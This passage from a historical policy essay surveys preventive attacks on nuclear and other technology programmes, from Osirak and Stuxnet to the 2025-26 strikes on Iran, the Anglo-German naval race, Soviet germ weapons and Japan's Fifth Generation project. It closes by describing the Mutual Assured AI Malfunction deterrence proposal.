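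Israel itself destroyed the reactor on 6 September and did not publicly acknowledge the strike until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the ruins. Few governments condemned Israel.

The raid on Al-Kibar was probably the most successful of these attacks. Syria is not known to have tried to replace the reactor, and in 2014 the Islamic State group captured the area. Syria had depended on one building and on foreign engineers, whereas Iraq in 1981 had scientists who could start again by another method. But civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody can tell how long the effect would have lasted in a stable country.

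### Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran

The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm probably got in on a memory stick or a contractor's computer. It searched for the equipment that controlled the centrifuges' speed, normally about 1,064 turns a second. It raised the speed to 1,410, close to the rotors' limit, for fifteen minutes, and about four weeks later it slowed them almost to a stop. Meanwhile, the operators saw normal readings on their screens.

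Stuxnet broke roughly 1,000 of Iran's 9,000 or so centrifuges. American officials told The New York Times that the sabotage had set Iran back eighteen months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in 2013, using IAEA figures to show that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during that period. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and had about 19,000 by late 2013, so the officials' estimate looks too high. The officials may have been comparing Iran's progress with how fast it would have expanded without the sabotage, which nobody can measure.

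The 2015 nuclear agreement had a larger visible effect. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted closer inspection. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped observing the agreed limits.

Iran then twice raised its level of enrichment soon after an attack. In November 2020 a remote-controlled gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the founder of Iran's weapons work. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran began enriching to 60% that week. Sanctions gave Iran another reason to enrich further, so the attacks may have influenced the timing more than the decision.

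### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Israel also hit an unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak (Reuters, 2025). The campaign was preventive, since Iran had no nuclear weapon with which to attack, though Israel called it preemptive. The IAEA had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme.

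Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme differed widely. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, probably closer to two. Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

These estimates partly measured different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry takes years, but Iran may not need one to make a few bombs. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing began. Most of the separation needed to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons, was already done. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, compared with about two thirds of an atom at 60% and about a ninth at 90%. With further enrichment,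 which a small hidden plant might be able to do, the stock would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick.

### Iran up to December 2026

In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that, sixteen months later, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites or said what had happened to the enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

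The agency is also worried about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time in a much wider war. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later reportedly struck Natanz again. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, but the two sides missed a 17 August deadline for a nuclear agreement, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready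 to engage in talks* (2026). In early December Iran's foreign minister said that diplomacy was still possible but that Iran did not trust the United States. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility* describes a new site at Behjatabad whose purpose is unclear. Researchers have not ruled out a nuclear connection. In 1964, Robert Johnson predicted that China would rebuild underground after a strike.

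The bombing did far more physical damage than Stuxnet, and there is no public evidence that Iran has since built a bomb. But other governments now know less about its programme than they did in June 2025. In Axios's *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman said the attacks might have left the danger greater than it would have been with full IAEA access. Whether they did depends on Iran's intentions. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, argues that the war showed the folly of staying close to a bomb without building one. Iran's leaders could conclude that they should give up enrichment, or that they should have finished the weapon.

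### What the datasets show

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

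In a later survey, Fuhrmann traces this sense of threat mainly to a history of violent conflict with the target and to the target's authoritarian government. Israel never attacked Algeria, which may have wanted a bomb, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. Every non-nuclear state attacked before the survey was undemocratic, although democracies such as Britain, France and India also built bombs.

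Fuhrmann and Kreps counted serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks, so their finding about retaliation explains why leaders want to strike better than why they go ahead. It therefore need not conflict with the American decision not to bomb China in 1964, when fear of a wider war mattered a great deal. Kennedy's government would count as a positive case for considering a strike, even though his successor held back.

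In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether strikes worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The most effective strikes came long before the target was close to a weapon, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. Only a few of the sixteen attacks happened in peacetime, so the peacetime result depends heavily on how one judges Osirak.

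Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* uses a broader definition that includes sabotage, cyberattacks and killings, and also covers attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons. It counts seventy operations between 1940 and 2023, based on open sources. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. The rate rose from about two every three years before 2020 to nearly four a year.

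Horschig calls this only a slight upward trend, and much of it comes from operations attributed to Israel, without which the total is far lower. Better reporting may also explain part of the rise, because a secret operation was less likely to reach the newspapers in 1955 than in 2022. Some recent entries may not have been attempts to stop a weapon. In 2022, for example, a Russian group tried to hack three American national laboratories, and Horschig says its purpose is unknown.

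### Scientists as targets

Jordan and Whitlark, in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, have collected nearly 100 instances from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries targeted scientists in nine national programmes. Since 1950 the most frequent victims have worked for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. The total includes non-lethal cases such as the Allied capture of German physicists in 1945.

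Ten scientists in Iran's programme died in attacks between 2007 and the start of the June 2025 war. Israel killed at least fourteen more in the war's first days, including Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation who had survived a car bomb in 2010. The earlier killers had mostly worked in secret, using guns or car bombs, but Israel immediately claimed responsibility for the 2025 killings.

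Israel's army called the killings a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Jordan and Whitlark doubt that such killings work, because thousands of other scientists may be working in Iran and the dead can become martyrs who strengthen support for the programme. Killing a few specialists might delay a project if nobody else knows how to do their work, such as designing the explosives for a bomb. It would delay enrichment much less, because Iran has practised it for two decades and recorded it in manuals and drawings. Killings can also frighten people away from the work, but nobody has published good evidence of how many Iranian scientists left because of them.

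### Attacks on universities and research institutes

On 15 June 2025, Iranian missiles hit the Weizmann Institute of Science, south of Tel Aviv. They killed nobody there but destroyed or damaged dozens of laboratories, including some that worked on cancer and heart disease. Many Israelis saw the strike as revenge for Israel's killing of Iranian scientists. Weizmann physicists had helped to start Israel's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but the attack could not have been meant to stop Israel from getting nuclear weapons, because it has had them since the late 1960s.

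The American and Israeli strikes of 2026 damaged far more research sites. *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* (Ramezani, 2026) reports that Iran's science minister counted more than thirty institutions hit directly. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) reports that an official later put the number of damaged scientific centres at 44 and the cost at about $1.9 billion. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, but photographs and reports from many outlets confirm that the damage was extensive.

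Israel gave military reasons for some of these attacks. Fabian's *IDF says it hit Tehran university site* reported that Israel accused Malek Ashtar University, which Iran's defence ministry runs, of developing parts for nuclear weapons. Israel also struck Imam Hossein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, and called the campus a "civilian cover" for weapons development. JNS's *Israeli strike hits covert Iranian nuclear site* reported that in early March Israel hit a partly underground compound outside Tehran, where it said scientists were secretly working on a critical part of a bomb. None of these sites was an ordinary university department, but outsiders have not been able to check Israel's specific claims.

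Other cases are harder to explain. In early April strikes wrecked the Laser and Plasma Research Institute at Shahid Beheshti University and much of the Pasteur Institute, a century-old public health centre. On 6 April a strike destroyed a computing centre at Sharif University of Technology, the country's leading engineering school. Ramezani notes that the attack also destroyed an institute at Sharif that the United States had sanctioned over alleged links to drones. A Sharif economics professor's description of the university as "a purely academic institution", quoted in AP's *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), is therefore too simple. Lasers also have military uses, including uranium enrichment, and two of the nuclear scientists whom attackers bombed in 2010 taught at Shahid Beheshti. No comparable explanation is evident for the Pasteur Institute.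 At the time, the two governments had given no official reason for hitting the country's main universities, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*.

International law protects universities unless they contribute to military action, and an attacker in doubt must presume that they don't. Ramezani points out that the decision often rests on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot challenge. In late March the Revolutionary Guards threatened to retaliate by striking American and Israeli universities in the region, and the American University of Beirut moved its teaching online for two days.

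### How often attackers have chosen research

The table groups the recorded attacks into twelve campaigns. It leaves out abandoned plans and computer break-ins that may have been ordinary spying. A "research site" is any university, institute or laboratory, whatever work went on there.

| Campaign | Bottleneck | People | Research site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies against Germany, 1942–45 | Heavy water; uranium works | Physicists captured | Berlin institute, perhaps by chance |
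| United States against Japan, 1945 | – | – | Tokyo laboratory, by chance; cyclotrons, on purpose |
| Israel against Iraq, 1979–81 | Osirak | Al-Meshad, probably | Osirak, as a research reactor |
| Iran against Iraq, 1980 | Osirak, slightly damaged | – | Tuwaitha laboratories |
| Iraq against Iran, 1984–88 | Bushehr power plant | – | – |
| United States and Britain against Iraq, 1991–98 | Enrichment plants; machine tools | – | Tuwaitha |
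| Iraq against Israel, 1991 | Dimona reactor, missed | – | – |
| Israel against Syria, 2007 | Al-Kibar | – | – |
| Israel and United States against Iran, 2007–24 | Centrifuges | Ten killed | – |
| Israel and United States against Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants; Arak reactor | At least 14 killed | Centrifuge workshop at a Tehran research centre |
| Iran against Israel, June 2025 | – | – | Weizmann Institute |
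| United States and Israel against Iran, 2026 | Natanz | Scientists killed | More than 30 institutions |
| **Number of campaigns** | **10** | **5** | **8** |

Attackers targeted bottlenecks in ten of the twelve campaigns, though Iraq bombed Bushehr mainly as part of a wider attack on Iran's economy. Eight campaigns hit research sites, but fewer targeted foundational research. The Tokyo laboratory burned by chance, the Americans bombed Tuwaitha in 1991 because the weapons programme was using it, and the Tehran workshop made parts for centrifuges.

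American troops broke up Japan's cyclotrons after its surrender. This is the only clear case of a government destroying basic-science equipment to hold back another country's nuclear work. Some of the 2026 strikes may be further cases, if they were meant to weaken Iranian science generally, but nobody has shown that they were.

A research reactor can belong to both categories. Scientists use it to study materials and make medical isotopes, but it can also make plutonium. Israel bombed Osirak because of the plutonium it could make, so Osirak belongs mainly with the bottlenecks. An attacker could not have stopped the weapons work without also stopping the science, because both needed the same core.

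Scientists are harder to classify, because the same person may teach undergraduates and advise a weapons project. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, whom Israel killed in June 2025, was a theoretical physicist and the head of Islamic Azad University, but Israel regarded him as part of the weapons programme. If that was right, he was a target because of what he could contribute to a bomb, and his academic post does little to explain his death. The killings are therefore weak evidence that states attack basic science, but they show that working at a university does not protect a scientist from attack.

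### Data centres in the 2026 war

The 2026 war also damaged AI facilities. Sharif University's computing centre supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The university's president said that the attackers wanted to stop Iran's progress in AI. That is possible, but the centre also ran the university's websites and online teaching, and Iran was far behind the leading AI developers.

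In early March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran chose them deliberately, to make people hesitate about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure, but that this failed. The strikes show that a government at war will treat data centres as targets. They are poor evidence that a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI project, since the fighting had already begun and Iran was trying to put pressure on America's partners.

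The leading AI countries resemble Iraq or Iran much more than Syria, because they have many people who could rebuild what an attacker destroyed, and they would have good reason to do it in secret. Until the bombing began, inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had. No agency keeps a comparable count of AI chips, so a government that bombed a rival's data centres might have even less idea of what remained.

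## Battleships, germ weapons and computers: races outside the nuclear field

All the cases so far involve nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, so their pattern may partly result from the rare materials and huge plants that an atomic bomb needs. Three other races help test this. Britain and Germany competed in battleships before the First World War, the Soviet Union developed germ weapons after promising not to, and in the 1980s the United States responded to a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers.

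### The Anglo-German naval race, 1898–1914

In 1898 and 1900 the German parliament passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted about two large warships for every three British ones. He thought a fleet of that size would make war so risky for Britain that it would have to treat Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

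In December 1906 Britain put HMS Dreadnought into service. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the British navy, claimed in a 1907 letter to the King that the ship had "paralysed" German building. Germany hesitated, but then began building its own dreadnoughts, and a 1908 law raised the rate to four large ships a year. The new type also made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of those than Germany did.

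Both governments gave their fleets very high priority. The British navy's planned budget for 1914 was about £51.5 million, or roughly 2% of national income. That was five times the share that the United States spent on the atomic bomb in 1944, though the comparison is loose because the British money paid for a whole navy.

Much of this was public. German law set a building timetable that anyone could read, and both parliaments voted on the ships. Krupp, which made Germany's naval guns, let British officers tour its works several times between 1901 and 1907. But Britain hid the design details of its first battlecruisers, fast ships with battleship guns, and apparently fed false figures to the press, according to the German historian Hans Hallmann, whose account is summarised in the Nelson Evening Mail's *Germans Hoaxed* (1939). Germany expected the British ships to have 9.2-inch guns, so it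 built the cruiser Blücher with 8.2-inch guns, but the British ships had 12-inch guns. The deception worked only briefly. Germany authorised its first battlecruiser in 1907, and Hallmann's account rated it a better all-round ship than the first British ones.

### The scare of 1909

In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that German yards were collecting materials for battleships they were not due to start until the following April. It raised its forecast of German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 from 13 to 17, and thought 21 possible, against 18 British ships. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* examines where these figures came from.

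Britain had no secret service until late 1909, and its navy had only £500 a year for spying, so the navy relied on naval attachés and the arms trade. Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers reported that the German company Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. All the main British arms companies together used about that much in a year. Another manufacturer, H. H. Mulliner, had warned in 1906 that Krupp was expanding. Both men's companies stood to gain from British orders, and a senior officer asked for confirmation of Mulliner's report from "an unprejudiced source". The attachés confirmed it, as did a visiting Argentine naval commission in 1909 that had inspected the German yards.

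The reports were accurate. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, though he said he did it to get a better price. But neither ship entered service early. The British had judged German building speed from the excellent shipyards and gun factories. They missed the slow official procedures and the late deliveries of armour, almost all of which came from one group of companies. American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missile factories fifty years later. Anyone who estimates Chinese AI progress from announcements of data centres or chip factories runs the same risk, because the slowest step may be one that outsiders can't see.

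Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts, up from two the year before. Ministers who wanted to save money, led by David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, had fought the increase. Churchill later said that the Admiralty had asked for six ships and these ministers had offered four. The senior admirals let it be known that they would all resign if the cabinet ignored their warnings. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, had got the job largely because the prime minister expected him to resist naval spending, but the intelligence convinced him and he sided with the admirals.

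The most influential experts in this case wanted more weapons, whereas the atomic scientists who objected in 1945 wanted restraint. The debate was also far more open than any Leslie Groves allowed. Hansard (1909), the record of Parliament, shows McKenna answering a question about what the Admiralty had known of German shipbuilding and when.

German critics pointed out that Britain could always outspend Germany and that the fleet was making Britain an enemy. Tirpitz blocked any compromise, and talks in Berlin in 1912 failed. By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. 1914-1918-online concludes that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started. It also concludes that the race did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914, although the hostility it created left less room for diplomacy.

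Prestige helped keep the shipbuilding going, because crowds at fleet reviews and ship launches had come to see a great navy as the mark of a great nation. Hatz reports that Barnhart's study of the space race also stresses how prestige helped drive the United States and the Soviet Union, and suggests that it may do the same in AI.

### Fisher's suggestion

In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen and seized the fleet of neutral Denmark to keep it out of French hands. Fisher suggested a similar preventive attack, in peacetime, on the German fleet in harbour at Kiel. He reportedly raised the idea with King Edward VII in autumn 1904, and the King answered, "My God Fisher, you must be mad."

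Fisher (1919), in *Memories*, recalls urging the King again in early 1908 to "Copenhagen" the German fleet. He says the proposal was discarded and regrets that Britain had no leader bold enough to give the order. To show how good the chance had been, he writes that Britain then had seven dreadnoughts "fit to fight" and Germany had none. Only Dreadnought itself had entered service by then, and the other six were afloat but unfinished, so the book is not a reliable guide to how practical the plan was.

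It isn't clear that Fisher wanted an attack at all. Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, argues that he was trying to frighten Germany out of starting a war, but Fisher's own minister, Lord Selborne, wrote in December 1904 that he had been serious about attacking. The Admiralty's records contain no study of an attack on Kiel, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because Fisher preferred to keep his war plans in his head. He also told the story to a journalist he had only just met, which suggests that he wanted Berlin to hear it.

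German leaders did hear of this. That winter, friendly newspapers in London called for the destruction of the German fleet, and the Kaiser and his commanders came to think a surprise attack was likely. They discussed seizing parts of Denmark to keep the British out of the Baltic, and accepted in their report that this would violate Danish neutrality. The army chief objected to sparing the troops, but the Kaiser overruled him. British ministers found the fear absurd. In January 1905 the German ambassador in London wrote home that the British "do not realise that we fear them".

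Dunley thinks the policy worked, because the Kaiser gave way in a crisis over Morocco in 1906 partly out of fear of the British navy. But the threats also gave Germany reasons to arm. In February 1905 a junior British minister boasted in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had read that war was declared, and the Kaiser told the British ambassador that Germany would probably have to enlarge its fleet. Fisher's suggestion therefore did some of the harm of a preventive attack, although Britain never made one.

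The target was finished warships. Nobody is known to have proposed attacking Krupp's factories or Germany's naval designers, but this is weak evidence of restraint towards research, because in 1904 there was no air force to reach them. Britain could also stay ahead more safely by building more ships.

### Soviet germ weapons after 1972

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The superpowers then settled the final text, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 with no inspection system.

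The Soviet government signed the treaty but expanded its own biological weapons programme. It decided on the expansion at about the time Nixon was closing the American programme, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. New methods in biology had made such weapons seem more promising. Some Soviet biologists also had their own reason to encourage the generals, since Stalin's government had suppressed genetics and military money was a way to rebuild it.

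The programme had five military facilities, and nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked for it under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. These institutes and plants belonged to the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy head, later wrote that Biopreparat alone had employed about 30,000 people.

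Many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had ended its germ weapons programme. American intelligence had fed this suspicion in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely suggested a clandestine programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the main historians of the Soviet programme, calling the campaign "a horrendous mistake". Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that they think the false belief may have caused a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production.

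It is hard to say how much the belief mattered. The Soviet Union had its own military reasons for wanting the weapons, and the people who ran the institutes needed an American threat to justify their budgets. But the United States really had renounced the weapons, and hardly anyone whose job depended on doubting this was persuaded.

Dissent inside the programme was nearly invisible. Scientists could not publish an objection or petition a parliament, and they had good pay and equipment. The full scale of the programme became known only when senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty, and Alibekov left for the United States in 1992. Alibekov had visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He wrote that he found no sign of a programme there, and that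 officials in Moscow still wanted a report that one existed.

No plan to attack the Soviet institutes is publicly known. Western governments had suspected a violation for years but did not know its extent, and bombing a nuclear superpower would have been reckless in any case. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and obtained visits to some of the sites. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, write that Gorbachev tried to end the work but that neither Britain nor the United States ever got clear evidence that he had succeeded. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia later denied it again, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still finds considerable uncertainty about how much of it Russia has dismantled.

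This case is a bad sign for any promise to stop developing a kind of AI. Other states may not believe a state that keeps such a promise, and one that breaks it can hide the work in institutes that also do ordinary science. Even an inspector inside a Soviet laboratory would have struggled to tell military work from civilian, and an inspector in a data centre would have a similar problem.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

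In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The fifth was meant to have many processors working together to reason from stored knowledge, and eventually to understand speech and translate between languages. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, started with about 40 young researchers, most of them on loan from computer companies.

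Very little of this was secret. The ministry had presented its plans at an international conference in 1981, and ICOT published its results and welcomed foreign visitors.

Americans were alarmed because Japanese companies had already beaten them in cars and televisions and were overtaking them in memory chips. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate computing and called for a national effort to compete. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He had helped found companies that sold them, so he had a commercial interest in the alarm, as Mulliner had in the naval scare, although he also knew the subject better than almost anyone.

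The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced its Strategic Computing programme in October 1983 and planned to spend $600 million on it in the first five years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their 2002 history of the programme, put the total at about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA had wanted such a programme anyway, and the Japanese project helped it persuade Congress. DARPA promised the armed forces three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help admirals manage a battle.

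American companies pooled some of their research in a new consortium, MCC, under a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. In 1984 Congress relaxed competition law to make such ventures legally safer. Britain started a £350 million programme, and the European Community started another. In 1986 Washington made Japan agree to stop selling memory chips below cost and to buy more foreign ones, and in 1987 it put tariffs of 100% on $300 million of Japanese electronic goods. These trade measures concerned chips that Japan was already selling in huge numbers, so they were a response to its industrial success more than to ICOT.

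### The computer scientists' objections

Computer scientists who disliked the military aims could say so in public. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began as an electronic mailing list at a Xerox laboratory in California. In 1984 three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of DARPA's plan. They noted that under the plan, defence against nuclear missiles would depend almost completely on automated systems, because people would react too slowly. They argued that nobody could make such systems reliable, since war produces situations that programmers have not foreseen and nobody can test the software under real conditions. They feared that faith in AI would lead governments to hand over decisions that people ought to make.

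They did not stop the programme. DARPA had paid for much of American AI research since the 1960s, so a researcher who refused its money might have had to leave the field. Some people in the field also worried that DARPA was promising too much and that the disappointment would hurt everyone.

### What the two programmes produced

The Fifth Generation project cost a little over $400 million in ten years, or about $40 million a year. IBM alone was spending roughly $2 billion a year on research and development when the project began. ICOT built working parallel computers, but few companies wanted them, because ordinary machines had become fast and cheap enough to do the same work. It did not come close to building computers that could converse or translate well. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

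Strategic Computing also missed its main targets. Its self-driving vehicle eventually reached about 20 kilometres an hour on a road near Denver, but shadows could confuse it, and the army lost interest. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems was also collapsing. The programme did fund useful work on parallel computers and train researchers. It also helped to pay for a van at Carnegie Mellon University that in 1989 learned to steer with a small neural network. This was an early example of the approach behind today's AI, though neither government had planned on that approach.

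American officials had mistaken a modest research project for a national drive to control computing. They responded by spending more than twice as much a year, which was fairly harmless. Nobody suggested attacking ICOT. Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil, and destroying ICOT's offices would have achieved nothing because its researchers published their results.

### Comparing the three races

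| | Naval race | Soviet germ weapons | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State priority | Very high on both sides | High in the Soviet Union; the US had stopped | Modest in Japan; higher in the US |
| Secrecy | Public budgets, secret designs | Almost total | Very little in Japan |
| Dissent | Ministers resisted the cost; admirals wanted more ships | Defection | Public criticism by computer scientists |
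| Preventive attack | Suggested and rejected | No known plan | None; spending and trade measures |
| Main misjudgement | Britain overrated German building speed | Moscow thought the US had continued | The US overrated Japan's plan |

Exaggerated fear of a rival also occurs outside nuclear races, but not in all of them. It was greatest where outsiders could see plans or factories but not the obstacles to using them. Western governments, by contrast, could see almost nothing of the Soviet germ-weapons programme and underestimated it until 1989.

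None of the three races led to a preventive attack on research or any other target. This is only weak evidence that states consider research off limits, because each rival had a more specific reason to hold back. The races do show that governments have other ways to deal with a feared technology and usually try to outspend a rival first.

The Fifth Generation episode is the best guide to most of today's AI competition. The technology is closely related, private companies do much of the work, researchers publish a good deal of it, and the US government has again relied on trade measures and spending. It is a poor guide to the danger of war, because China is a nuclear-armed rival and Japan was an ally. It may also encourage complacency, because ICOT never produced much that customers wanted, whereas Chinese companies already sell capable models. The naval race is a better guide to how two hostile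 powers with similar industries behave, and the Soviet germ weapons case is the most relevant for a state considering an agreement that nobody can check.

### Being first or adopting widely

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why Japan's challenge failed. He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it furthest through its economy, which need not be the country that invented it. Electricity and computers raised productivity only after thousands of ordinary businesses had learned to use them, which took decades. Japan's dominance in memory chips and consumer electronics was therefore not enough, although many people think a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

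Ding thinks skills largely decide which countries do this best. Besides a few brilliant laboratories, a country needs many competent engineers who can fit the technology to a factory or a hospital. American universities trained far more software engineers than Japanese ones did in the 1980s, and American businesses put computers to use more widely. Ding finds the same pattern in Britain's early use of machinery and in the American rise before the First World War, when Germany led in much of chemistry.

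This argument is a more specific version of the objection that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. It implies that a seven-month lead in the best model would matter less than how well a country's companies, schools and public services use models that are nearly as good. China's "AI Plus" policy is consistent with that view, although Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

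Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, but a military advantage can matter within a year, as Britain feared in 1909. The historical cases also don't show whether AI that does AI research would turn a small lead into a large one, because none of them involved a technology that improved itself.

If Ding is right, though, a preventive attack on AI would make even less sense than one on ICOT. An air raid could not have destroyed the American advantage in computing, which was spread across thousands of offices, factories and university courses.

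## Proposals to stop or deter a rival's AI project by sabotage

A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence might feel it had to attack the rival's data centres, while one that cared mainly about spreading AI through its own economy would gain little by doing so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of a rival's superintelligence to deter states from seeking dominance. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to dominate its rivals would face the threat of sabotage by them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

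### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state's rival is close to building superintelligence, the state will disable the project rather than wait to see how it turns out. They reason that a rival that loses control of the system would endanger everyone, while one that keeps control might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The rival could promise to use its power peacefully, but nobody would have a good reason to believe the promise.

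The main worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. A small lead could then become very large. If research ran ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons why states could disrupt a rival's AI project. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the time and money spent would slow its research.

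The proposed responses escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project and could then sabotage it covertly. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to show growing alarm and give the rival another chance to stop.

Much of the design of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from the Cold War. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons and neither could safely attack. Under MAIM, governments would likewise avoid fortifying their AI projects. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and accept inspections, as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory.

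Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it threatens to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call attacks under MAIM preemptive, though most would be preventive.

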